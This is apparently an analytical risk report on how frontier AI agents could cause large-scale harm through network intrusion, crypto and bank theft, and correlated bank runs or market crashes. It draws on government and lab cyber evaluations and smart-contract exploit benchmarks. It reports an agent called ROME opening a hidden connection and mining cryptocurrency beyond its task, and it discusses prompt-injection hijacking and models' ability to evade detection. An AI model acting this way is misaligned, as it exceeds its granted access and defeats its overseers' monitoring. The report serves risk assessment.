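An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

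AISI found that, besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC wants companies to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

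GPT-6.2 Astra beat this network in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. Because every run was against the same network, the result is much weaker evidence about what share of well-secured networks the model could beat. If a network contains one mistake that a model is good at finding, the model may well find it every time.

### What Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy's router did contain such a mistake. AISI's technical report lists several other limitations, most of which made the attack easier.

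| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the attacker | Could a later test change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A router error exposed protected internal services | Easier | Yes, by correcting the router |
| No human or AI team responded to alarms | Easier | Yes, by adding one |
| Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly on the simulated hardware | Easier | Probably, with different hardware |
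| Windows machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier, though many real companies also update late | Yes |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear | Yes, at greater cost |
| There were no real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, with nobody to trick and fewer weak spots | Only partly |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier | Yes, but the test would then measure the safeguards too |

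AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. The router error let them skip that stage and reach the internal services directly. The results are therefore good evidence that these models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal services, but weaker evidence that they could get in from the outside.

This matters less because real attackers can also get a foothold by buying a stolen password, deceiving an employee or, as with prompt injection, hijacking an agent that already has access. The error is also somewhat realistic, since specialists built this network and a national agency helped review it, yet a serious mistake still got through. Ordinary companies presumably make more such mistakes.

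The lack of defenders is harder to dismiss. A large company usually has a security operations centre, a team that investigates alarms and can disconnect a machine or lock an account. Zero Energy had automated security software but no such team. Some victims would notice an attack too late, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and Hugging Face took two days, about three times as long, to detect OpenAI's models in July 2026. But a team that responded within an hour of the first alarm might well stop the same attack.

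Much then depends on whether the models can avoid raising alarms, and the best evidence on this is fairly reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on separate short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94%. But it was hardly any better at evasion, or getting past security measures undetected, where it scored 52% against the older model's 51%. Irregular's results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, which may be better at evasion.

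A range with active defenders would therefore be the most useful next test. AISI said in its report on Mythos Preview that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. AISI could correct the router and install the missing updates at the same time.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance in public use, because the models were tested without the safeguards that apply there. The lack of safeguards does not make the results a weaker measure of capability.

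AISI may also have underestimated what the models can do. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, and it noted that a larger budget, a person steering the agent or a better harness could improve the results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consultancy in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore don't rule out success with better support.

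### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had already put Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra, in its top category for cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working means of using it.
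- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

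OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser test, opening a file was enough for the attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of the system.

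These results are impressive, but whether they meet the first condition is a matter of judgment. The condition requires "many" hardened systems, and the announcement describes only a few. It also requires that no human intervene, and OpenAI did not say how much its experts helped. The company had no simple incentive to exaggerate. A Critical rating makes a model sound powerful, but it also obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did so.

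Zero Energy tests the second condition more directly. The models attacked a hardened network after being given a goal but no method. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the Critical level.

### Irregular's results on real software

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and reached a more cautious conclusion about hardened targets. Its FrontierCyber benchmark contains 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty.

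| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

The difficulty labels do not predict model performance well. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at every level below Elite.

Both models failed every Elite challenge, but there were at most about 30 of these. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and no more than about 17% of any group, so around 200 of the 226 must have been Easy, Medium or Hard. A model with a 5% chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all 30 about a fifth of the time. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra could not reliably solve Elite challenges, but doesn't rule out that it could occasionally solve one.

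Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the model defeated a hardened browser and operating system.

One of Irregular's cases shows how close the two findings are. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the protective sandbox around web pages. Against an ordinary installation, the attack would have needed a further flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reported that Astra managed that extra step in OpenAI's assessment. Different budgets, harnesses or amounts of expert help could explain why it succeeded in one test and not the other. Irregular also doesn't define "fully hardened", so it may have used a stricter standard.

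AISI's results are easier to reconcile with Irregular's, because hardening a network is different from hardening a single product. A company can use excellent software throughout and still connect it badly, as AISI did with its router, and an attacker can exploit that connection without defeating the strongest product. GPT-6 Astra could therefore take over Zero Energy every time and still fail all of Irregular's Elite challenges.

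The network result is probably more relevant to most companies, because few are as well set up as Zero Energy and an attacker who wants their data can usually choose the weakest way in.

### Attacking many targets

An attacker who doesn't care which company falls can also make up for a low success rate by trying many of them. Nobody knows how often an agent would succeed against a randomly chosen company. Suppose the chance is only 1%, and that an attacker sends agents against 300 companies whose results are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success is

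1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At $50 a try, the whole campaign would cost about $15,000.

That price is optimistic, because $50 was the cost of the fastest success on Zero Energy. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168, the campaign would cost about $50,000, and at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 it would cost about $129,000. Failures can also cost more than successes, because a run ends when it reaches the goal but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. The attacker could stop every run at $50 but would then lose many of the slower successes. Even so, an organised criminal group could afford any of these sums.

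The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Companies differ, so an average of 1% might mean that three of the 300 have almost no protection and the other 297 cannot be breached. The attacker would then be nearly certain to get into at least one company, but a larger budget would not get it into the 297. The three are also unlikely to be the companies where a break-in would do the most damage.

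Companies also use the same software. Suppose all 300 rely on one product, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that lets it into every copy. The average number of break-ins is still three, and the chance of at least one falls from 95% to 1%. But the agent now has a 1% chance of breaking into all 300 companies, whereas with independent targets its chance of breaking into ten or more was about 0.1%.

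So independence makes a small crime more likely but a very large one less likely. For large-scale harm, the main concern is a shared flaw, and GPT-6 Astra has already found roughly this kind of flaw in Irregular's tests. The flaw, previously unknown, is in a widely used database system and would let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands on it. Irregular is reporting its discoveries to the organisations responsible. Many copies of such a database will be behind firewalls that block outsiders from connecting, so the number of victims would be well below the number of installations.

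An attacker also does better to hit all targets at once than one at a time, because defenders who catch one attempt can block later ones.

### From a break-in to large-scale harm

AISI ended each run when the model gained administrative control of the research systems. An attacker with that control could generally read, change or delete whatever is on those machines. Gaining control does no damage by itself, and the damage that could follow depends mostly on whose network it is.

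Very few companies could lose $1 billion from a single break-in. Even Merck, one of the largest drug makers in the world, lost less than that to NotPetya. In the example with 300 independent companies, the attacker gets into three on average, so each break-in would have to cost more than $330 million for the total to reach $1 billion. If the typical loss were $5 million, the attacker would need 200 successful break-ins, which would take about 20,000 targets at a 1% success rate. At $168 per attempt, the model usage would cost about $3.4 million.

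An attacker would find it harder to avoid detection and do lasting harm than to pay for a campaign of that size. It would have to keep 20,000 intrusions going without defenders spotting the pattern or the model's developer closing the accounts. GPT-6 Astra's evasion score suggests that many of the intrusions would raise alarms. Good backups can also prevent lasting harm in the networks the attacker enters.

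An agent could avoid most of these difficulties by attacking a single well-chosen target. If it gained administrative control of a software supplier, it could try to reach the supplier's customers through an update, as NotPetya's makers did. Software suppliers vary greatly in how well they protect themselves. Zero Energy suggests that good design alone may not keep the best models out of a supplier's network, but it cannot show whether an agent could then tamper with an update, get it past the supplier's checks and have customers install it before anyone noticed.

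To reach the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, an attacker would generally have to disrupt a service that people's safety depends on, such as a hospital or a power grid.

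## What AI agents could do with bank accounts, payments and crypto

An AI agent could pay for servers, services or people that help it cause harm, or it could steal money. Even without theft, many agents moving money at once might start a bank run or a market crash.

A single theft can reach $1 billion. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. Crypto analysts blamed a North Korean hacking unit (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make this kind of crime much worse soon. The theft shows how much a single target can lose, but it doesn't show that an AI agent could have done it. Agents have taken far smaller sums in tests.

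### Trials with real money

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully". The second phase used newer models and better tools, including a display of what Claudius had paid for each item. The shop then rarely made a weekly loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

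One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Adding a second agent as its manager helped much less. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a bad sign for companies that plan to have one AI approve another's payments.

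Staff could still fool Claudius, which once announced that an employee called Mihir was the shop's new chief executive. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius could buy things only through a person, so the trial provides little evidence about an agent with its own bank card. In a later Anthropic trial, Project Deal, Claude agents bargained over staff members' belongings. Anthropic reports that one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls because its user had let it buy itself a present for under $5.

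Other trials gave agents more direct control of money. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives. After a little over two weeks, four had lost money. GPT-5 lost more than 60%, while the best performer, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, gained about 22%. Two weeks is too short to tell skill from luck, and all six models are now old.

In at least one documented case, an AI agent took resources nobody had given it. In a December 2025 paper, researchers linked to Alibaba described training an agent called ROME. The company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. Mining is an obvious way for an agent to turn computing power into money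 because it requires no customers or bank account. It does require a crypto wallet, but anyone can create one without an identity check by generating a pair of cryptographic keys.

### How much money an attack needs

Using AI agents to attack 300 companies would cost roughly $50,000, which an organised gang could easily afford. Criminals also sell ready-made access to company networks, often for a few thousand dollars or less, so cost is not what limits misuse.

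An agent with no backer would find it harder to raise $50,000. In one message, Claudius's manager reported revenue of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, and the shop still had to pay for its stock out of that. Theft could raise the money much faster. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real thefts from programs that run on blockchains, in which the thief made a median of $49,000. A theft of that size would roughly cover the cost of the campaign against 300 companies.

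Money would help an AI agent most with plans that need people. In 2025 criminals bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer data from Coinbase, an American crypto exchange. Coinbase estimated this would cost it $180 million to $400 million. An agent with funds could email the same kind of offers. It would still have to get past the target's defences and avoid detection, and more money helps only a little with either.

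### Tests on smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out without an employee's approval. Its code is usually public, and if the code has a flaw, an attacker can often take the money directly. This makes smart contracts convenient for measuring what an agent could steal. Researchers copy the blockchain as it stood just before a real theft, let the agent attack the copy, and add up what it would have stolen.

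The main tests come from Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic; OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026); Peng, Wu and Zhou's *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026); and Huang and colleagues.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, late 2025 (Xiao and colleagues) | Find and exploit flaws that real thieves used after the model's training data ended | Claude Opus 4.5: 13 of 20 contracts, $3.7 million |
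| EVMbench, February 2026 (OpenAI) | Exploit serious flaws, most of them from public auditing competitions | GPT-5.3-Codex: 71.0% |
| Recent incidents, March 2026 (Peng and colleagues) | Find and exploit the flaws behind 22 new thefts, without hints | No success in 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 (Huang and colleagues) | Exploit 200 past cases after being told the faulty function and the type of flaw | GPT-5.5: score of 43.7%, $57.4 million |

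Agents failed every time in one test and succeeded on most contracts in the other, even though both tests used thefts too recent for the models to have seen. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. SCONE-bench gave each agent the contract's source code, its balances and a million units of the blockchain's currency. Peng and colleagues made their agents fetch such information and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Their best agent still identified 65% of the flaws, so the agents were much better at finding a weakness than at using it to steal money.

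OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four of EVMbench's "high severity" issues could not be exploited in practice. This affects the part of the test that asks agents to list flaws more than it affects the 71% exploit score, because an agent gets credit for an exploit only if it drains the funds. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts have had more scrutiny than the ones in its test.

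None of the four tests includes GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that took over Zero Energy. Progress on smart contracts was already quick. GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored only 33.3% on EVMbench. It is reasonable to expect today's best models to score considerably higher than the models in the table.

In a test closer to a real theft, Xiao and colleagues also ran two models against simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. The developers of one contract had added a calculator so that users could estimate their rewards, but had forgotten to make it read-only. Each use credited the user with extra tokens, so the agent used it repeatedly and then sold the tokens.

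Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of only $218. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues expected costs to fall. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### Whether smart contracts could yield $1 billion

In SCONE-bench's simulations of thefts from 2025, the amount AI agents took doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, reaching $4.6 million for the best three models together. The total can't keep growing at that rate, which would take it past $1 billion in about ten months, because agents can take only what the contracts in the test contained. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total, and Xiao and colleagues expected the growth to level off.

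In the same study, the amount an attack brought in depended on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the attack's complexity. An agent that became twice as good at finding flaws would therefore not necessarily steal twice as much, since the contracts holding the most money may also be the best checked.

Real thefts give a better sense of the limit. In the cases from 2020 to 2026 that Huang and colleagues collected, thieves made about $1.1 billion in total, including $513 million from a single case. An agent that had carried out all of these thefts would barely have reached the threshold for large-scale harm, and only by exploiting six years' worth of flaws.

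A flaw in a single smart contract that holds a lot of money could still cause large losses. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a well-known trading service, by exploiting the way its code rounded numbers. OpenAI says smart contracts secure more than $100 billion, so a flaw shared by several large services could plausibly cost $1 billion.

### Stolen keys

Smart-contract tests also leave out wallet breaches, through which thieves take most of the money. Anyone who has a crypto wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises payments, can empty the wallet, however good the code is. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK counted $268.2 million in crypto losses in November 2026, of which eleven wallet breaches made up $207.6 million. Flaws in smart contracts therefore caused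 at most 23% of that month's losses.

To steal a key, an attacker usually has to break into a company's network or deceive someone who works there, so the models' success on Zero Energy is more relevant than their scores on smart contracts. Companies outside crypto can be victims too. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports figures from another security company that put November's largest loss, about $133 million, at a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa.

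*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports losses of $8.74 billion for 2026 up to the start of November, against $2.51 billion for 2025. Two thefts make up most of both totals. Binance lost $6.3 billion in 2026, and Bybit, another exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in 2025. Without them, losses would still have risen from about $1 billion to about $2.4 billion. AI may have contributed to that increase, but a handful of other large thefts could also account for it.

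### Why crypto is harder to get back

Thousands of computers keep copies of a blockchain's ledger, and they accept any payment that carries a valid signature. A thief who has the owner's key can produce a signature as valid as the owner's. Once the network has confirmed the payment, no bank or administrator has the authority to undo it.

Victims can sometimes stop the thief from spending the money, though. Exchanges can freeze accounts, and companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can usually block particular wallets. Binance's chief executive, Yi He, estimated that about $3 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen, according to Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026). Even if Binance recovers all of that, it will still have lost more than three times the $1 billion threshold.

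A bank transfer passes through at least two institutions that know their customers and can hold or return a payment. Some transfers take days to settle, which gives the victim time to report the fraud. In 2024 an FBI team that helps fraud victims got banks to freeze about $562 million of the $848 million at stake in its cases, or 66%.

Wires and instant payments are normally final once they arrive, so the victim's bank can only ask for the money back, and it may already be gone. An agent could make recovery harder by forwarding stolen money through several accounts within minutes, before the victim notices the theft.

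### AI-assisted fraud

Many thieves can persuade people to send them money, so they don't need to break into anything. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 about fraud involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion people reported losing to all internet crime.

These figures could be too low or too high. Many victims never report the crime, and others do not know that a program wrote the messages they received. But "involving AI" can also mean that a human scammer used a cloned voice on one phone call, rather than an agent running the fraud by itself. The $893 million total is close to the threshold, but it is the sum of thousands of separate crimes, so it does not count as one incident or connected campaign.

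There is some evidence that AI makes fraudsters more productive. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, found that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without. Larger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, so this doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference.

Fraud against companies brings in much more per victim. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million in 15 transfers after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. A gang would need 40 frauds of that size to reach $1 billion.

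In November, The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported that CERT-In, India's national cyber security agency, had warned of attackers using AI to exploit trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies. Such attacks could become more dangerous than ordinary fraud because a company's payment system can send far more money at once than a person can.

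### A billion dollars through bank accounts

Suppose an agent has taken over personal bank accounts that each allow $10,000 in transfers a day. To move $1 billion, it would need

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $10,000 = 100,000 account-days

The agent could use 10,000 accounts for ten days, but each account would have to contain $100,000, and few do. The median American household had about $8,000 in its bank accounts in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. The agent would also need thousands of accounts to receive the money, and both the owners and their banks would have to miss the transfers for more than a week.

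In February 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly as much with 35 payment orders. They broke into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and obtained its credentials for SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. They then ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account there. The average order was for about $27 million. One of the personal accounts in the example would take more than seven years to send that much.

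The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million. It held back the rest partly through luck, because some included the address of a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" matched a name on a sanctions list. Another bank queried one of the five payments, for $20 million, because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". The remaining $81 million reached Manila, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

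The kind of account therefore matters much more than the number of accounts. An agent that can release payments for a central bank or a multinational company is more dangerous than thousands of agents with access to personal accounts. So a survey of how many people give an agent access to their bank account would be a poor measure of the risk of a billion-dollar theft.

Judging by Zero Energy, today's best models could probably carry out a break-in like the one at Bangladesh Bank, at least if nobody was defending the network. But the thieves also learned how the bank handled its payments, tampered with its software to hide the orders, and timed the theft for a weekend. They had accomplices in Manila with bank accounts in false names. There is much less evidence that an agent could do all of this alone, and banks have strengthened their controls on SWIFT since then. However, a criminal group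 could supply the accomplices and leave the hacking to the agent.

### What banks let outside agents do

In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money. Customers can still let authorised services read their balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week.

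The banks' restrictions differ slightly. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts, though customers can give certain data-sharing providers read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan gave the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" as its reason for restricting agents.

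Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could easily move a customer's spare cash to an account that pays 3% or more. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on their interest-free deposits, which is close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own agent-like tool that may soon move customers' idle cash for them, which Muse can't do.

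The banks' decision is weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are, since the banks would have had good reason to block harmless ones too. The security concern may still be valid, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

It is also unclear how well the rules work. A few days after the announcements, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reported that major US banks were detecting and removing agents already acting in customers' accounts. Nobody knows how many agents the banks miss. An agent that uses the customer's own browser and password can look much like the customer. Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) reported that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

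The rules are mainly useful against mistakes and prompt injection, because they stop a well-meaning customer's agent from making payments. They do much less against a thief with a stolen password, who would ignore them. To stop thieves, banks depend on their usual defences, such as daily limits and checks on unusual payments.

### Spending limits in agent payment schemes

Payment companies are building ways for agents to pay within set limits. Google announced one of the main schemes, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed.

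Suppose a man wants concert tickets that go on sale while he is asleep. He signs a mandate that lets his agent buy two tickets for up to $200 in total. When the sale opens, the agent can buy them only on those terms. If he is awake, he can instead sign for the exact tickets and price. In both cases the seller and the bank can later check what he agreed to.

Stripe, which processes online payments, has developed payment tokens for agents. Each token works only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so an attacker who steals one can do little with it. This is much safer than giving an agent a card number, because the payment system enforces the limits even if the agent ignores its instructions.

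An agent can still make a bad purchase within its spending limit. For example, a prompt injection could send it to a fraudulent ticket seller that charges $199, though an attacker would need about five million such victims to steal $1 billion.

Crypto payments give less protection. Coinbase's x402 system lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, with no card or bank account. Owners can set spending limits on some wallets, but an agent that holds the private key to an ordinary wallet can spend everything in it, and there is no card company to refund the money. Spending limits also don't restrain agents in corporate finance departments, because a legitimate payment there may be tens of millions of dollars.

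### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Nobody has settled who is liable when an agent makes a payment its user didn't want. According to Albu, Bank of America is working on rules with agent developers, and US officials think the law may need clarifying. In November, PYMNTS's *Banks Face Agentic AI’s Twin Tests* (2026) still said banks need to control the legal risk from customers delegating financial decisions.

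The difficulty in the United States comes partly from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer can lose no more than $50, provided they report the theft within two business days of learning of it. But this protection generally doesn't apply if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made the payment. For example, someone who lends a nephew a bank card bears the loss if he takes too much, unless they had already told the bank that he may no longer use it.

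A bank could argue that an agent is like the nephew, because the customer chose to give it the password. The customer could reply that the law refers to a "person", which an agent is not. Prompt injection makes the case even harder, because the customer authorised the agent, a stranger decided where the money went, and the agent's developer failed to prevent it. A court could reasonably blame any of the three, or the bank that let the payment through.

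Companies generally have less protection than consumers. If a bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to, the company usually bears the loss. Payments large enough to matter for a billion-dollar theft come from company accounts, so businesses that give agents access to those accounts already have a strong financial reason to be careful.

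## Bank runs and market crashes from many agents acting alike

AI agents could also cause a financial disaster without breaking into anything or disobeying anyone. If a million agents move their owners' savings out of the same bank on the same morning, the bank may fail. This differs from theft because the owners agreed to the transfers. In market manipulation, one person or company misleads others into trading at a false price, whereas here there may be no culprit because many agents are making the same sensible decision at once.

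Developers' safeguards do little to prevent this. Training a model to refuse requests for malware doesn't stop it from carrying out a legitimate request such as "move my savings somewhere safer". In terms of the fourth premise, thousands of customers direct the agents, and none of them wants the result.

### A deposit run at machine speed

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, this makes even a sound bank vulnerable to a run, because a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first.

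Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits, and agents look after $15 billion of it. The bank has $8 billion in cash and can raise another $1.5 billion an hour by borrowing or selling bonds. A run might go like this:

1. A rival offers a better interest rate, or a rumour spreads that the bank has made large losses.
2. Each agent has an instruction such as "keep my savings safe and earning a good rate", so it orders a transfer.
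3. Within ten minutes the agents have ordered out all $15 billion. The bank has raised only $0.25 billion by then, which leaves it $6.75 billion short.
4. The bank delays payments, which gives everyone else a good reason to leave too.
5. It sells bonds in a hurry. Selling $10 billion of them at 10% below their value costs it $1 billion, so a false rumour of losses can come true.

If people had withdrawn the same $15 billion evenly over ten hours, the bank could have paid them all, because it would have raised another $15 billion in that time.

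Bank runs had already become much faster without AI agents. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. It expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first. They initially estimated that the failure would cost the US deposit insurance fund $20 billion, so losses from a single run can far exceed the $1 billion threshold. The run did not cause all of that loss, because SVB's bonds had already fallen in value.

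In a speech on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said AI agents could speed up bank runs. He said agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). That would leave too little time for banks to find cash or for regulators to step in. Barr was describing a possibility, and Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that he gave no estimate of how often such runs might happen.

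### Why such runs are unlikely for now

Six weeks earlier, experts had told a banking newspaper that bank runs driven by AI agents were possible but unlikely, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia (Crosman 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*).

An agent would face considerable hurdles in moving a customer's money. Large US banks have since said they won't let outside agents do this. Even with the bank's permission, an agent would need an account at another bank to send the money to and would have to stay within daily transfer limits. Many ordinary transfers also take a day or more to arrive.

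Inertia is a weaker reason. Millions of people leave money in accounts that pay almost no interest because moving it is tedious, and such an agent would move it for them. But they would have to set up the agent and trust it with their savings, and people who have ignored better rates for years may well not bother.

Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to withdraw their money because of a rumour. They might still move it for a better interest rate, but a bank can slow those withdrawals by raising its own rate. The higher rate would reduce the bank's profits, but the money would go to savers, so it wouldn't be a loss to society in the way a bank failure is.

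Companies are a bigger worry than households because they often keep far more in a bank than the insurance covers. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. A few hundred corporate finance departments running similar agents could start a serious run even if no households took part.

Stablecoins lack some of these hurdles, since holders can sell them at any hour without a bank's permission. In March 2023 the company behind USDC, a dollar stablecoin, said $3.3 billion of its reserves was stuck at SVB. USDC's price fell to about 88 cents over a weekend and recovered after the US government guaranteed SVB's deposits. Agents already use stablecoins. Charles reports more than 138 million transactions by AI bots through Coinbase's x402 system. Most such payments are probably small, and an agent that buys data for a few cents is unlikely to hold enough to matter in a run.

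### How similar models could crash a market

The second danger is that traders' agents all sell the same thing. For example, a court might publish an ambiguous ruling about a large company. Human analysts would disagree about it, so some would sell to others who wanted to buy. But if most traders rely on a few models trained on much the same data, the models may all interpret the ruling as bad news. With many sellers and few buyers, the price drops. Investors who borrowed to buy shares must then repay their lenders or put up more cash, which forces more selling, even by investors who think the models are wrong.

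A little correlation makes a large difference. Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell one unit, with equal chances. If they decide independently, the typical gap between buyers and sellers is √100 = 10 units. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is ρ, the typical gap becomes

√(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the market has to absorb an imbalance of about 71 units, seven times as large as before, although no fund is trading more.

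Barr also warned that traders using a small group of models might respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). But he said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. Radiocor's *BoE* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had already said in June that authorities must prepare for agents whose correlated behaviour amplifies market swings.

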